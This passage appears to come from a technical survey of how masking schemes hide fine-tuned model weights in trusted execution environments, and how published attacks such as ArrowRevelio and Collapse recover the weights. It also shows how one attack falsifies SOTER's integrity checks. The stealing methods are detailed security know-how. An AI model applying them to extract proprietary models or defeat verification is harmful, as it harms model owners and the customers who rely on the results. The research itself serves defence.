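| ViT, CIFAR-100 (images) | 44.1% | 55.2% | 89.9% | 92.8% |
| BERT-Base, SST-2 (sentiment) | 55.3% | 73.5% | 91.7% | 91.9% |
| BERT-Base, QNLI (questions) | 70.6% | 63.4% | 90.9% | 90.6% |
| GPT-2, MNLI (inference) | 42.6% | 48.9% | 81.2% | 81.2% |
| GPT-2 XL, SST-2 (sentiment) | 67.0% | 60.2% | 95.0% | 95.0% |

Against ArrowCloak, the attacker averaged 1.10 times the black-box baseline across all twelve combinations, compared with 1.65 times against the best earlier scheme. The paper's claim of a 6.5-fold improvement compares only the amounts above the baseline, 0.65 and 0.10. Results varied widely. The attacker beat the baseline in nine of the twelve combinations, and did so by 18 percentage points on sentiment classification with BERT-Base. ArrowCloak came close on average to meeting the paper's standard that exposed weights should be worthless, but it fell short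 on some tasks.

When Wang, Dong and colleagues increased the attacker's share of the training data from 1% to 50%, the average advantage over the black-box baseline stayed at about 10%. On models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only a low-rank correction to each weight matrix, ArrowMatch reached 1.01 times the baseline against ArrowCloak and at least 1.66 times against the older schemes.

A direct measurement of the columns' directions supported the same conclusion. After masking, the exposed columns had an average cosine distance of about 0.90 from their public counterparts (an angle of roughly 84°), compared with almost exactly 1 (90°) for randomly paired columns.

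Wang, Dong and colleagues measured ArrowCloak's speed on a desktop computer with an SGX processor and a GeForce GTX 1080, a consumer GPU from 2016. GPT-2 XL took 23.3 seconds per input when it ran entirely in the TEE and 6.4 seconds with ArrowCloak. The smaller models gained less, and the average speed-up was 2.83 times. Recovering the results in the TEE took 41% of the time, more than any other step, while the GPU's work took 16%.

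This speed-up is not directly comparable with LoRO's larger factor of 75 because the two were measured on different hardware and software. *Slalom*, which protects the inputs but not the weights, is a more useful comparison because it ran in the same framework. It took 4.3 seconds for GPT-2 XL, so also hiding the weights increased the time by about half.

### Dense masks with dependent entries

Xiong and colleagues base their scheme on the claim that a dense mask hides the distribution of the weights. Wang, Dong and colleagues base theirs on the claim that the added vector hides the weights' directions, which they supplement with a hardness argument from cryptography. Each claim addresses the attack that the same group had just devised, but neither establishes that the exposed matrix as a whole is safe to release.

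The gap arises because a mask can change every entry of a matrix even though the mask's own entries depend on one another. In the rank-one mask R from the first example, the top-left corner contains 1 and 3 in one row and 2 and 6 in the next. The diagonal products are equal (1 × 6 = 3 × 2), so anyone who knows three of the numbers can calculate the fourth. The same holds for any two rows and two columns of a rank-one matrix. A 4,096-wide mask of rank one has 16.8 million entries, but 8,191 numbers determine all of them. At rank 8, 65,472 numbers are enough, or one for every 256 entries.

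Statistics of individual entries cannot reveal this dependence. Randomly shuffling all the entries of a rank-8 mask would leave their mean, variance and histogram unchanged, but would almost certainly raise the rank to the maximum. The shuffled mask would be far harder to remove, and correcting for it would take far too much computation for the TEE, yet a security test based on the distribution of the entries would give the same result for both masks.

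Comparing each exposed column only with public columns has a similar limitation, because it ignores how the exposed columns relate to one another. In the three-column example, ArrowCloak turned all the columns towards the same vector v. The second column turned by 56°, which looks like good protection when that column is considered alone. However, the exposed columns are all within 23° of one another, while the original columns were between 51° and 80° apart. ArrowMatch never compares exposed columns with each other, so its failure against ArrowCloak doesn't show how well the scheme hides v.

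An attacker sees the mask only in combination with the weights, so the dependence among the mask's entries does not by itself prove that the attacker can remove it. LoRO and ArrowCloak needed to show that the weights obscure the mask's structure well enough, but their reported tests did not address this. In August and September 2026, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, and Zhou and colleagues, published attacks that exploit this structure.

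## What one masked matrix still reveals

A low-rank mask changes every entry of a weight matrix, but it shifts each column only along directions in the r-dimensional mask subspace. Anyone who knows this subspace can remove the mask by projecting the masked weights onto the directions perpendicular to it. This leaves the perpendicular part of each original weight column, which Zhou and colleagues say leaks "in clear text". If a column has n entries, that part has n − r dimensions. With a rank-2 mask on BERT-Base, it covers 766 of each column's 768 dimensions.

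### A projection worked by hand

Let W be the 3 by 3 identity matrix, and let the mask be uv^T with u = (1, 2, 2) and v = (3, 1, 2):

```
      W            u v^T          exposed
  1   0   0      3   1   2      4   1   2
  0   1   0  +   6   2   4  =   6   3   4
  0   0   1      6   2   4      6   2   5
```

To project a column c away from u, the attacker subtracts (u·c / u·u)u, where the dot stands for the dot product and u·u = 9. For the first exposed column, u·c = 4 + 12 + 12 = 28, which gives

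(4, 6, 6) − (28/9)(1, 2, 2) = (8/9, −2/9, −2/9).

The first column of W gives the same result:

(1, 0, 0) − (1/9)(1, 2, 2) = (8/9, −2/9, −2/9).

The other two columns also agree, at (−2/9, 5/9, −4/9) and (−2/9, −4/9, 5/9). The attacker now knows that the first secret column is (8/9, −2/9, −2/9) + t(1, 2, 2) for some number t, but not that t is 1/9. The attacker cannot determine t from the exposed matrix, because adding a multiple of u to a column of W and subtracting it from the same column of the mask leaves the sum unchanged. A rank-r mask hides r such numbers per column.

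The attacker can get a good guess for the missing number from the public base model. Suppose the public counterpart of the first column is (1, 0.1, 0), at a distance of 0.1 from the secret column. Its value of t is 1.2/9, which gives the attacker a reconstruction of about (1.02, 0.04, 0.04), at a distance of 0.067 from the secret one. The gain is modest because the mask covers one of only three dimensions. In 768 dimensions, a random rank-2 subspace contains on average only 2/768 of the squared difference between the secret column and the public one, and the attacker recovers the rest.

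An attacker who skips the projection gets nothing useful. Zhou and colleagues trained surrogates directly from LoRO's exposed weights and reached an average accuracy of 41% over ten model-task pairs, compared with 63% for the black-box baseline. A scheme can therefore pass a test that skips the projection even though an attacker who performs it can recover most of each column.

### Finding the subspace in a single exposure

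The TEE keeps A secret, so the attacker must estimate the mask subspace from the exposed weights. The standard tool is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one terms in order of strength. Each term's strength is its singular value, and its column direction is its left singular vector. A strong mask adds a large combination of the same few directions to every column, so it dominates the first terms of the sum.

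In the example, W has three singular values of 1, while the mask has one nonzero singular value, 11.2, which is the length of u times the length of v. The exposed matrix has singular values of 12.05, 1.00 and 0.83. The attacker can infer from the sharp drop after the first value that the mask has rank one. The attacker can also compute the leading left singular vector from the nine exposed numbers alone. Scaled to the length of u, this vector is (1.12, 1.94, 2.00), which is 2.7° from the true direction, (1, 2, 2).

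Liu and colleagues worked out when this estimate is reliable. They first subtract the average column from every exposed column, so that the SVD reflects differences among the columns. They then multiply the centred matrix by its own transpose. For a rank-one mask, the product is

G = λaa^T + R.

Here a is the mask direction, scaled to length one. The mask's strength λ is the squared length of the shared mask vector, multiplied by the sum of the squared deviations of the mask coefficients from their average. R contains every term that involves the weights, and δ is the largest factor by which R can stretch a vector. If â is the leading left singular vector and θ its angle to a, then

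sin²θ ≤ 2δ/λ.

The proof starts from the fact that â maximizes x^T G x over unit vectors x, so â^T G â ≥ a^T G a. Substituting for G gives λ(â·a)² + â^T R â ≥ λ + a^T R a. Both terms with R are at most δ in absolute value, so λ(1 − (â·a)²) ≤ 2δ. Since 1 − (â·a)² = sin²θ, this gives λ sin²θ ≤ 2δ.

The bound tightens as matrices get wider if the mask coefficients vary from column to column, the squared length of the shared vector grows at least in proportion to the number of columns, and the average squared length of the weight columns stays bounded. Under these assumptions, the ratio δ/λ shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width, so larger models should be easier to attack.

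Liu and colleagues measured the ratio on every ArrowCloak-masked matrix in three classifiers, based on ViT, BERT-Base and GPT-2. The ratio never exceeded 0.00059, and at that value the bound guarantees an error below 2°. The actual error was at most 0.032°, so the bound is very loose. The shared vector is a weighted sum of the weight columns, so they also checked whether the columns might cancel one another in it. Even in the worst layer, the vector typically kept a third of the squared length it would have if the columns were perpendicular.

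The estimate can fail if the mask is weak, or if the weights have a strong direction of their own, which the SVD then returns instead. A strong direction in the weights may not help the owner much, because the attacker can recognise it by computing the left singular vectors of the public model, which reordering columns does not change. Column scaling makes this comparison less exact.

The strength λ is also zero when every column receives the same multiple of the shared vector. This doesn't protect the owner, because subtracting the average column then removes the mask completely. The spectral condition is sufficient for the attack, but a mask that violates it can still be unsafe.

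### Large masks and small masks

An owner might hope to choose a mask size that hides the weights without revealing the mask. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, calculated how well the SVD finds a rank-one matrix added to a large random one. In their Gaussian example, the large matrix has independent random entries. For masking, the large matrix represents the weights and the rank-one matrix represents the mask.

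For a square matrix with columns of length one, their formulas put a threshold at a mask singular value of 1. Below it, the leading singular vector of a very large matrix carries no information about the mask direction. Above it, a mask with singular value s gives an error of sin θ = 1/s. The mask's strength is spread over n columns, so it adds a vector of length s/√n to a typical column. The table applies these rules to a matrix of width n = 4,096, for which √n = 64. It assumes the mask vector is perpendicular to the column, which is nearly true of random directions in so many dimensions.

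| Length of the mask relative to a typical weight column | Angle by which it turns the column | Error in the estimated mask direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1/64 | 0.9° | 90° (no information) |
| 1/10 | 5.7° | 9.0° |
| 1 | 45° | 0.9° |
| 10 | 84° | 0.09° |
| 100 | 89° | 0.009° |

An attacker can recover a mask's direction to within a degree even when the mask is only as long as the weights. ArrowCloak's masks are far longer. In a BERT-Base matrix of width 768, the mask on a typical column is roughly 146 times as long as the scaled weights, by the estimate in the discussion of rounding. At that ratio, the formula predicts an error of 0.014°, close to the median of 0.016° that Liu and colleagues measured.

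A larger mask also doesn't leave a larger remainder after the projection. If the attacker's direction is off by an angle θ, a fraction sin θ of the mask remains. In every table row above the threshold, the remainder is 1/64 of the column's length, because the error shrinks by the same factor that the mask grows. In the BERT-Base case it is about 4%. Enlarging the mask therefore reduces the owner's numerical precision without adding any secrecy against this attack.

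A mask too small for the SVD to detect barely changes the weights. At the detection threshold, it turns a column by 0.9°, less than the roughly 2° by which fine-tuning turns an average column. ArrowMatch could match such columns to the public ones without removing the mask. A rank-8 mask with all eight components at the threshold would turn a column by about 2.5°, still far too little to prevent this matching.

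These figures depend on the weights resembling random noise. Trained matrices often have a few strong directions, and a mask of moderate size might go unnoticed among them. The threshold can also be lower, and Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi show that it vanishes for a random square matrix whose singular values are all equal. An attacker who can first subtract the public model does not have to search for the mask against the full weights.

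### Subtracting the public base model

LoRO adds a low-rank mask and leaves the columns in their places, so the attacker can subtract the public base model entry by entry. With W_pub for the public weights and F for the fine-tuning residual, the difference between the secret and the public weights, the result is

(W + AB^T) − W_pub = F + AB^T.

Zhou and colleagues broke LoRO in experiments, but they used several exposures of the same weights. The single-exposure analysis here is a derivation, and nobody appears to have tested it on a plain low-rank mask.

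The first case is full fine-tuning, in which training adjusts every weight. A turn of 2° corresponds to a residual about 3.5% as long as the column. The SVD now has to separate the mask only from this residual instead of the whole column, so if the residual resembles noise, the detection threshold falls by a factor of about 29. In a matrix of width 4,096, the SVD would fail to detect a rank-one mask only if the mask added less than about 1/1,800 of a column's length. A mask that small would barely change the residual, which is the only secret part of the weights.

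Research on fine-tuning suggests that the residual is spread out. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) measured its effective rank, an estimate of how many directions are needed to capture a matrix. For RoBERTa-base, which has the same width as BERT-Base, full fine-tuning on MNLI consistently gave an effective rank above 400, out of a possible 768. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a study of training language models by reinforcement learning, describes the change from full fine-tuning as "a diffuse field of tiny shifts". A strong mask of rank 8 should stand out clearly against such a residual.

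After finding the mask subspace, the attacker projects F + AB^T away from it and adds the public weights back. The reconstruction lacks the part of the residual that lies in the subspace. For a random rank-8 subspace in 4,096 dimensions, the missing part is on average 0.2% of the residual's squared length. Estimating the subspace adds a small error.

LoRA training changes the problem because it produces a low-rank residual. If the residual has rank k, the difference between the exposed and public weights has rank at most k + r, and both of its parts have the same kind of structure. A mask much stronger than the residual is still easy to identify from the largest singular values. A mask of similar strength is not, as a small case shows:

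```
  2   0       2   0       0   0       1   1       1  -1
  0   2   =   0   0   +   0   2   =   1   1   +  -1   1
```

All four matrices on the right have rank one. An attacker who sees only the matrix on the left cannot tell which split is correct, or which matrix in it is the mask.

Comparing directions with the public model would not settle the matter either. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA adds strong new singular vectors, which they call "intruder dimensions", that are nearly perpendicular to every singular vector of the original weights. In LLaMA2-7B, intruder dimensions appeared among the ten strongest directions of the fine-tuned matrices for LoRA ranks up to at least 256, whereas full fine-tuning produced almost none. A mask direction is also strong and new, so it could be mistaken for an intruder dimension.

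LoRA fine-tuning is the most favourable case for a plain low-rank mask, but the mask would have to be about as small as the change LoRA makes to the weights. In the experiments of *What Broke & Why*, that change was about one-seventh the size of the change from full fine-tuning.

The attacker would still learn a great deal about the residual. If the difference has the full rank k + r, its column and row spaces contain the residual's columns and rows. With k = r = 8, the attacker knows these two 16-dimensional spaces and has to determine only 16 × 16 = 256 numbers per matrix. Training a new rank-8 LoRA correction for a matrix of width 4,096 means adjusting 65,536 numbers. A small set of labelled examples might be enough to fit the 256, though this too is untested.

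LoRA leaves some layers unchanged, including the embedding layer, which turns words into vectors. If the owner masks such a layer, an attacker can subtract the public weights to recover the mask. The layer contains no secret, but its mask is useful to the attacker if other layers' masks use the same factors.

### ArrowRevelio

ArrowCloak scales and shuffles the columns as well as adding a rank-one mask, so the attacker does not know which public column to subtract from which exposed one. Liu and colleagues solved this with ArrowRevelio, an attack that removes the mask first and restores the order afterwards. It treats each weight matrix separately, in four stages:

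1. Subtract the average column from the exposed weights and take the leading left singular vector as the mask direction.
2. Project both the exposed and the public columns away from this direction.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of every projected exposed column to every projected public column, and pair the columns with the Hungarian algorithm.
4. For each pair, find the scale and the multiple of the mask direction that best reproduce the exposed column from the public one. Subtract that multiple from the exposed column and divide by the scale.

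Once the mask is gone, an exposed column again points almost the same way as its public counterpart, and ArrowMatch's original idea applies.

Liu and colleagues prove that the pairing is exactly right if, for every column, the correct match leads the best wrong match by more than

(8/ρ)√(2δ/λ)

in cosine similarity. Here ρ is the smallest share of its length that any column keeps after the true mask direction is removed. A column that points almost entirely along the mask direction makes ρ tiny, and the guarantee then fails. At the median ratio for GPT-2, the required lead is about 0.19/ρ. In that model, Liu and colleagues found that the best match led the second-best by 0.80 on average after the projection, so a typical column has plenty to spare.

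In stage 4, the attacker uses the public column only to fit two numbers and takes everything else from the exposed column, so most of the fine-tuning survives in the copy. The attacker loses two pieces of information per column. One is the change fine-tuning made along the mask direction, where the copy has the public value instead. The other is the change in the column's length, because a column that fine-tuning lengthened by 1% looks the same as one whose secret scale is 1% larger.

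Liu and colleagues tested the attack on six model-task pairs. They used the coefficient distributions in ArrowCloak's released code and drew new secrets for each layer. The attacker had only the exposed weights and the public model, with no queries to the deployed model and no task data. The first three rows show classification accuracy, and the fourth shows the Dice score, which measures how well a predicted outline overlaps the true one.

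| Model and task | Column positions recovered | Original model | Surrogate | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-100 (images) | 99.95% | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
| BERT-Base, SST-2 (sentiment) | 100% | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
| GPT-2, SST-2 (sentiment) | 100% | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |
| ViT, Kvasir-SEG (outlining polyps) | 99.92% | 89.61% | 87.58% | 98.35% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, jewelry images | 100% | – | – | – |
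| Stable Diffusion 2.1, emoji images | 100% | – | – | – |

The classifiers' surrogates came within 1.6 percentage points of the originals, inside the five-point margin that Zhou and colleagues use to define a successful theft. Two scored higher than the originals, but by only 0.23 points, too small a difference to be meaningful. ArrowMatch, which also uses task data, had stayed close to the black-box baseline against ArrowCloak. The complete attack on BERT-Base took 11.5 seconds on a machine with one workstation GPU.

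The attack misplaced a few columns in both ViT models. Liu and colleagues also made a synthetic victim by adding Gaussian noise to the public ViT weights, and the attack recovered 99.91% of its positions. Since the rate hardly changed with the kind of residual, the errors probably come from the ViT weights, perhaps from columns that are short or nearly alike.

The two Stable Diffusion models are the closest available test of a low-rank residual, because their owners trained them with LoRA. The attack placed every column correctly, but the evidence that it produced a working copy is weaker. Liu and colleagues generated images from the original and the surrogate with the same prompts and random seeds. The structural similarity between paired images was 0.61 for jewelry and 0.85 for emoji, where 1 means identical. Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to small errors that build up over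 the many steps of image generation. They do not report how closely the public model's images resemble the original's, so it is unclear from these scores how much of the fine-tuning the attacker captured. ArrowCloak's masks are also far stronger than a LoRA residual, so these runs did not test the confusion that can arise when mask and residual are of similar strength.

### The right public model

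ArrowRevelio needs the exact checkpoint the owner started from. Liu and colleagues tried the attack on the GPT-2 sentiment classifier with another public checkpoint, which had the same architecture but came from an independent training run. The attack recovered 0.09% of the column positions, about as many as random guessing, which places one column per matrix correctly on average. The surrogate's accuracy fell to 51.83% on the two-class task.

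The attacker can recognise a wrong checkpoint without knowing the secret weights. For each exposed column, Liu and colleagues subtracted the second-highest cosine similarity from the highest, then averaged the differences over the whole model. The correct checkpoint scored 0.805 and an unrelated one scored 0.009. This was an easy test because it had only two candidates and did not include a closely related checkpoint, such as an earlier version of the same model, which would be harder to distinguish from the correct one.

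An owner who starts from an unpublished base model would therefore defeat the matching stage. The attacker could still remove the mask, because finding its direction takes only the exposed weights, but would not know the order or scales of the columns. A plain low-rank mask has no permutation to undo. If the mask is strong and its rank-8 subspace is random, projecting that subspace out of a matrix of width 4,096 leaves an average of 99.8% of each column's squared length, in the right place and at the right scale, so the attacker would not need a public model.

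## What refreshed and reused masks reveal together

When a TEE refreshes a mask, it applies the new mask to the same weights, so an attacker who removes any one of the masks has the weights permanently. Designers of masking schemes have followed the standard cryptographic practice of changing keys regularly, but that practice works for messages because each new key protects a new message.

Reusing a fixed mask also gives the attacker no new information about W, as long as the TEE hides the inputs of every layer. The accelerator multiplies many inputs by the same exposed weights, but its owner could compute those products anyway. The plain input of the next layer, however, would reveal something about XW. Refreshing the mask gives the attacker a second equation with the same unknown, W.

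### Subtracting one exposure from another

Suppose the TEE releases W + A₁B₁^T and later, after a refresh, W + A₂B₂^T. The attacker subtracts the second matrix from the first:

(W + A₁B₁^T) − (W + A₂B₂^T) = A₁B₁^T − A₂B₂^T.

The subtraction cancels the weights and leaves the difference of two rank-r matrices, which has rank at most 2r. If the TEE drew the factors independently, the rank is almost certainly 2r, and the columns of the difference span a space that contains both mask subspaces. With a single exposure, the attacker has to find the mask among the weights, which can hide a weak mask. After the subtraction, only rounding errors can hide the masks. The attacker doesn't need the public base model for this step.

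Projecting either exposure away from the joint space removes its mask, but also removes 2r dimensions of every weight column. A second pair of exposures fills this gap. In the following example, each of the four masks has rank one and happens to change a single row of a 4 by 3 matrix:

```
  exposure 1      exposure 2      exposure 3      exposure 4
  8  -1   4       3   1   0       3   1   0       3   1   0
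  3   0   2       4   6   5       3   0   2       3   0   2
  0   4   1       0   4   1       7   5  -1       0   4   1
  2   1   5       2   1   5       2   1   5      -1   5   6
```

Exposures 1 and 2 differ only in the first two rows, so their last two rows are unmasked. Exposures 3 and 4 differ only in the last two rows, so their first two are unmasked. The attacker recovers W by combining the last two rows of exposure 1 with the first two of exposure 3. Real masks point in random directions and change every row, but the same reasoning applies once the attacker writes the columns in coordinates aligned with the mask directions.

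In general, let U₁₂ be the joint mask space of the first pair and U₃₄ that of the second. If two candidates for W both fit what the attacker knows, they agree after projection away from U₁₂, so every column of their difference lies in U₁₂. By the same argument, every column also lies in U₃₄. If the two spaces meet only at zero, the difference is zero, so W is uniquely determined. To compute each column of W, the attacker solves for 2r unknown mask coordinates in each space, or 4r in total. With a rank-8 mask on 4,096 rows, each column gives 4,096 equations in 32 unknowns.

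Zhou and colleagues note that independently drawn mask directions meet this condition almost surely when 4r is no larger than the number of rows. For a BERT-Base matrix with 768 rows, that includes every rank r up to 192. The argument does not depend on decimal numbers, so it also applies over a finite field.

Three exposures, rather than four, are enough to recover W from a plain low-rank mask, provided the three mask subspaces are independent. The joint spaces U₁₂ and U₁₃ then intersect in exactly the first mask's subspace. The attacker can isolate the second subspace in the same way, and projecting away from each of them in turn determines W. With two exposures, the attacker knows the sum of the two masks' column spaces and the sum of their row spaces, and only has to work out how the difference between the exposures splits into two rank-r parts. That leaves 2r² unknown numbers, or 128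 for a rank-8 mask, however large the matrix is. With one exposure of a 4,096-wide matrix under a rank-8 mask, an attacker who knew the mask subspace exactly would still be missing eight numbers per column, or 32,768 in total.

Refreshing also weakens a fully random mask on decimal numbers, but far more slowly. If the masks are independent and average to zero, averaging T exposures leaves W plus a remainder about 1/√T the size of a single mask. With such masks 146 times as long as the weights, the size estimated for ArrowCloak, an attacker would need about two million exposures to shrink the remainder to a tenth of the weights' length.

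An owner who still wants to refresh a low-rank mask would leak less by keeping A and redrawing only B. All the masks then lie in the same r-dimensional subspace. Subtracting one masked matrix from another reveals that subspace exactly, but the part of each weight column inside it stays masked, apart from what averaging gradually uncovers.

### How Collapse handles shuffled and rescaled columns

Plain subtraction fails against ArrowCloak, because a refresh also changes the order and the scale of the columns. Column 5 of one exposure may correspond to column 90 of the next, at three times the length. Collapse, the attack by Zhou and colleagues, works around both changes. It covers exposures of the form

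(W + S + Lₜ)DₜΠₜ,

where Lₜ is a low-rank mask, Dₜ scales the columns, Πₜ shuffles them, and S is a sparse mask. The TEE redraws everything except S at each refresh. This form covers any combination of the four disguises, in any order. Scaling a masked matrix, for example, gives (W + L)D = WD + LD, and LD is again a low-rank mask. LoRO's masks are the special case without S, D and Π.

To align the columns of two exposures, the attacker picks k columns from each, puts them side by side, and computes the rank. If both sets come from the same k original columns, the weights contribute k directions and the two masks contribute r each, so the rank is k + 2r. Each column in the first set with no match in the second raises the rank by one, up to a maximum of 2k. With r = 2 and k = 32, a perfect match gives rank 36, and 31 matching columns give 37. The rank is 64 when the sets share four columns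 or fewer.

The attacker starts from two random sets with a detectable overlap. In BERT-Base, random sets of 80 columns share more than four columns about 94% of the time. The attacker then swaps columns in one set, keeping each swap that increases the overlap, until the sets match. To find which columns are partners, the attacker removes one column from each set and repeats the rank test. The attacker then extends the pairing to the rest of the matrix by adding one column to each set at a time. The number of tests grows with the square of the number of columns. The attacker learns the order of the columns relative to one another in the different exposures, but not their places in the original matrix.

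To remove the masks, the attacker takes 2r aligned columns from each of a pair of exposures. These 4r vectors span 2r directions from the weights and 2r from the two masks. A separate set of columns spans other weight directions but the same mask directions, so the intersection of the two spans is the joint mask space. The attacker repeats this for a second pair and then solves for each column's mask coordinates as in the plain case, with one extra unknown for the change of scale. For a 768-row matrix at rank 2, this gives 768 equations in nine unknowns. Subtracting the mask leaves the weights with the sparse mask and one set of scales still applied.

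The attacker restores the order and lengths of the recovered columns with ArrowMatch's method, then compares their entries with those of the public model. Entries that differ unusually far probably belong to the sparse mask, so the attacker replaces them with the public values. Training on at most 1% of the task data corrects the remaining errors.

Collapse requires at least four usable exposures of the same weights and a mask rank small enough that the weight and mask directions are linearly independent for the column sets it selects. At rank 2, this means 12 independent directions in a 768-dimensional space. The rank tests also require numerical precision, because rounding errors give almost any matrix full rank and the attacker has to set a threshold below which a singular value counts as zero. A coarse number format would make that threshold harder to set, but it would also make the customer's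 results less accurate.

The main attack relies on a fixed sparse mask. For a TEE that also refreshes this mask, Zhou and colleagues propose running the rank tests on small random subsets of rows. Altered entries usually raise a subset's rank above normal, so repeated tests show where the alterations are. They report no experiment on this variant.

### Results against refreshed masks

Zhou and colleagues tested Collapse on BERT-Base, ViT-Base and two Qwen2.5 language models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) in ten model-task settings, with one random seed per setting. The table gives the surrogate's accuracy in percent. "Full access" means the attacker holds the unprotected weights and trains them further on the same 1% of task data. In the black-box baseline, the attacker has that data but only the public model.

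| Model and task | Black-box baseline | LoRO-type mask | ArrowCloak | All four disguises | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, CIFAR-100 | 68.44 | 90.36 | 89.82 | 90.62 | 90.44 |
| BERT-Base, MNLI | 45.80 | 84.86 | 83.59 | 83.69 | 84.67 |
| BERT-Base, QNLI | 63.48 | 90.62 | 90.62 | 89.97 | 90.43 |
| BERT-Base, SST-2 | 58.20 | 93.16 | 92.58 | 93.36 | 93.16 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, MNLI | 66.41 | 84.77 | 83.40 | 83.40 | 84.38 |
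| Qwen2.5-0.5B, QNLI | 62.11 | 89.26 | 91.60 | 89.84 | 91.99 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, SST-2 | 51.17 | 93.75 | 94.14 | 92.38 | 94.14 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MNLI | 72.36 | 89.26 | 88.48 | 89.28 | 91.41 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, QNLI | 67.58 | 93.36 | 92.97 | 92.26 | 93.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, SST-2 | 69.53 | 96.88 | 96.09 | 94.86 | 96.68 |
| Average | 62.51 | 90.63 | 90.33 | 89.97 | 91.11 |

Against the LoRO-type mask, the surrogates averaged 90.63%, half a point below full access and 28 points above the baseline. The largest shortfall from full access was 2.7 points, for the smaller Qwen model on QNLI. Each setting was run with only one seed, so differences of a point or two between the schemes mean little.

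The baseline may be too low. On SST-2, which has two classes, the smaller Qwen model reached only 51%, about chance, so an attacker who trained more carefully might do better without the exposed weights. The comparison with full access is more informative because it doesn't depend on the baseline.

Zhou and colleagues compared each stage with the true secrets, because the last stage includes training and high accuracy alone would not prove that the algebra works. They did this in three runs on BERT-Base and MNLI, using all four disguises. Collapse aligned 100% of the columns across exposures, recovered the low-rank masks with 99.97% similarity, and put every column in its original place. It also found 99.2% of the entries that the sparse mask had changed. The surrogates were good because the attacker had recovered almost the whole matrix before training began.

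### LoRO's refresh schedule

The 90.63% figure applies to a low-rank mask that the TEE redraws at every key change, and it is uncertain whether LoRO does this. Zhou and colleagues classify LoRO as a scheme that refreshes its masks, but the abstract and conference slides by Xiong and colleagues do not mention a refresh. The experiments also tested LoRO's weight transformation with refreshed masks, without sharing factors between layers. They show that a refreshed low-rank mask fails, which is broader than a break of LoRO but not quite equivalent to it.

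If LoRO never refreshes its masks, an attacker gets only one exposure of each matrix from a given device, so Collapse has no second exposure to compare it with. The weights are still not safe, because Liu and colleagues broke even ArrowCloak from a single exposure. Never refreshing the masks protects at most the r numbers per column that one exposure leaves undetermined.

Even this gain depends on how the owner distributes the model. If every phone draws its own mask for the same weights, an attacker who buys four phones has four exposures, even if no phone ever refreshes its mask. Reinstalling the app could have the same effect. To prevent this, the owner would have to use one mask for all devices. Sharing the mask adds little risk, since anyone who breaks into a single TEE can read the weights directly.

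An updated model raises a similar problem. Subtracting the old exposed weights from the new ones leaves the change in the weights plus the two masks. If the update was small, the masks stand out against it much as they do against a small fine-tuning residual. Zhou and colleagues conclude that "more frequent key rotation can weaken resistance to model extraction". Against a plain low-rank mask, nearly all of the damage comes with the first two refreshes, after which the frequency no longer matters.

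### Reused noise on the inputs

Saini and colleagues attacked a design that saves memory on input masks much as factor reuse does on weight masks. The TEE stores K secret noise vectors n₁, …, n_K and their products with the weights. For each input it draws fresh random coefficients α₁, …, α_K and uses the mask

m = α₁n₁ + … + α_Kn_K.

It can assemble the correction from the stored products with the same coefficients. With K = 10, the stored set takes only 0.7 MB for one layer of LLaMA-3 8B, and computing the correction takes 0.23 milliseconds instead of 70. Every mask is new, but all lie in the same K-dimensional space.

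The attack targeted a version of TransLinkGuard that uses such a stored set and hides the weights with a secret permutation. The accelerator computes the intermediate results that the TEE then masks and permutes, so an attacker who controls the accelerator can send the TEE any vector. This attacker departs from the protocol, unlike the honest-but-curious one.

The attacker first sends a vector of zeros slightly more than K times. The TEE returns only permuted noise, and these samples reveal the whole noise space. The attacker then sends vectors with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and projects the noise out of each answer. Suppose there is one stored noise vector, which is (1, 2, 2) after permutation, and the TEE answers the input (1, 0, 0) with (5, 11, 10). Projecting out (1, 2, 2) leaves (−2/9, 5/9, −4/9). The same projection applied to (0, 1, 0) gives the same result, so the permutation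 moves the first position to the second. One such query per position reveals the complete permutation, and with it the weights.

In simulations of the protocol, the attack never succeeded with fewer than K noise samples and always succeeded with K or more. The attacker does not need to know K in advance, because the rank of the collected samples stops growing when it reaches K. For LLaMA-3 8B, Saini and colleagues needed 14,346 queries and about 6.2 minutes per layer. The reconstructed model scored 82.34% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same score as the original. The attack required no public base model.

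Two obvious repairs failed to stop the attack. Mixing only a random subset of the stored vectors each time forced the attacker to collect more samples. Storing more vectors made the attack take proportionally longer, but memory limits K to about 56 for this model in a TEE with 128 MB. The noise bank of Batan Arachchige and colleagues avoids this weakness by using its noise only once.

A second attack needed no queries of zeros. SOTER checks that the accelerator's results are correct by hiding test vectors among the genuine inputs, and it makes each test vector by combining ten stored ones. Saini and colleagues collected two batches of vectors, each from slightly more than ten runs, and intersected the spaces spanned by the two batches. The genuine inputs differed between the batches, so the intersection contained only the space of the test vectors. An attacker who knows this space can answer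 the tests correctly and falsify all the other results.

### Shared factors on the weights

Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Saini and colleagues tested weight masks that share factors across layers, so we have to derive whether such masks fail in the same way. The answer depends on how the owner fine-tuned the model.

Part of the argument carries over. In the earlier seven-billion-parameter example, the TEE pairs 21 stored versions of A with 21 of B, all of rank 8. Every mask column in the model then lies in a space of at most 21 × 8 = 168 dimensions out of 4,096. This remains true if the TEE mixes the stored factors with fresh coefficients for each layer, as it does with input noise. An attacker who knew the whole space could project it away and keep about 96% of a random column's squared length.

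Learning that space is harder than in the input attack because the attacker cannot ask the TEE to mask a matrix of zeros. Subtracting one layer from another doesn't help, since their weights differ and do not cancel. The intersection used against SOTER also fails in its original form. SOTER's test vectors appear on their own among the inputs, but every exposed weight column is a sum of weights and mask, so the columns of two layers generally span no common mask direction that the attacker could isolate.

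The public base model can take the place of the zeros wherever fine-tuning left a masked matrix unchanged, since subtracting the public weights then gives the mask itself. With simple pairing, three masks known in this way can determine a fourth:

A₂B₂^T = (A₂B₁^T)(A₁B₁^T)⁺(A₁B₂^T).

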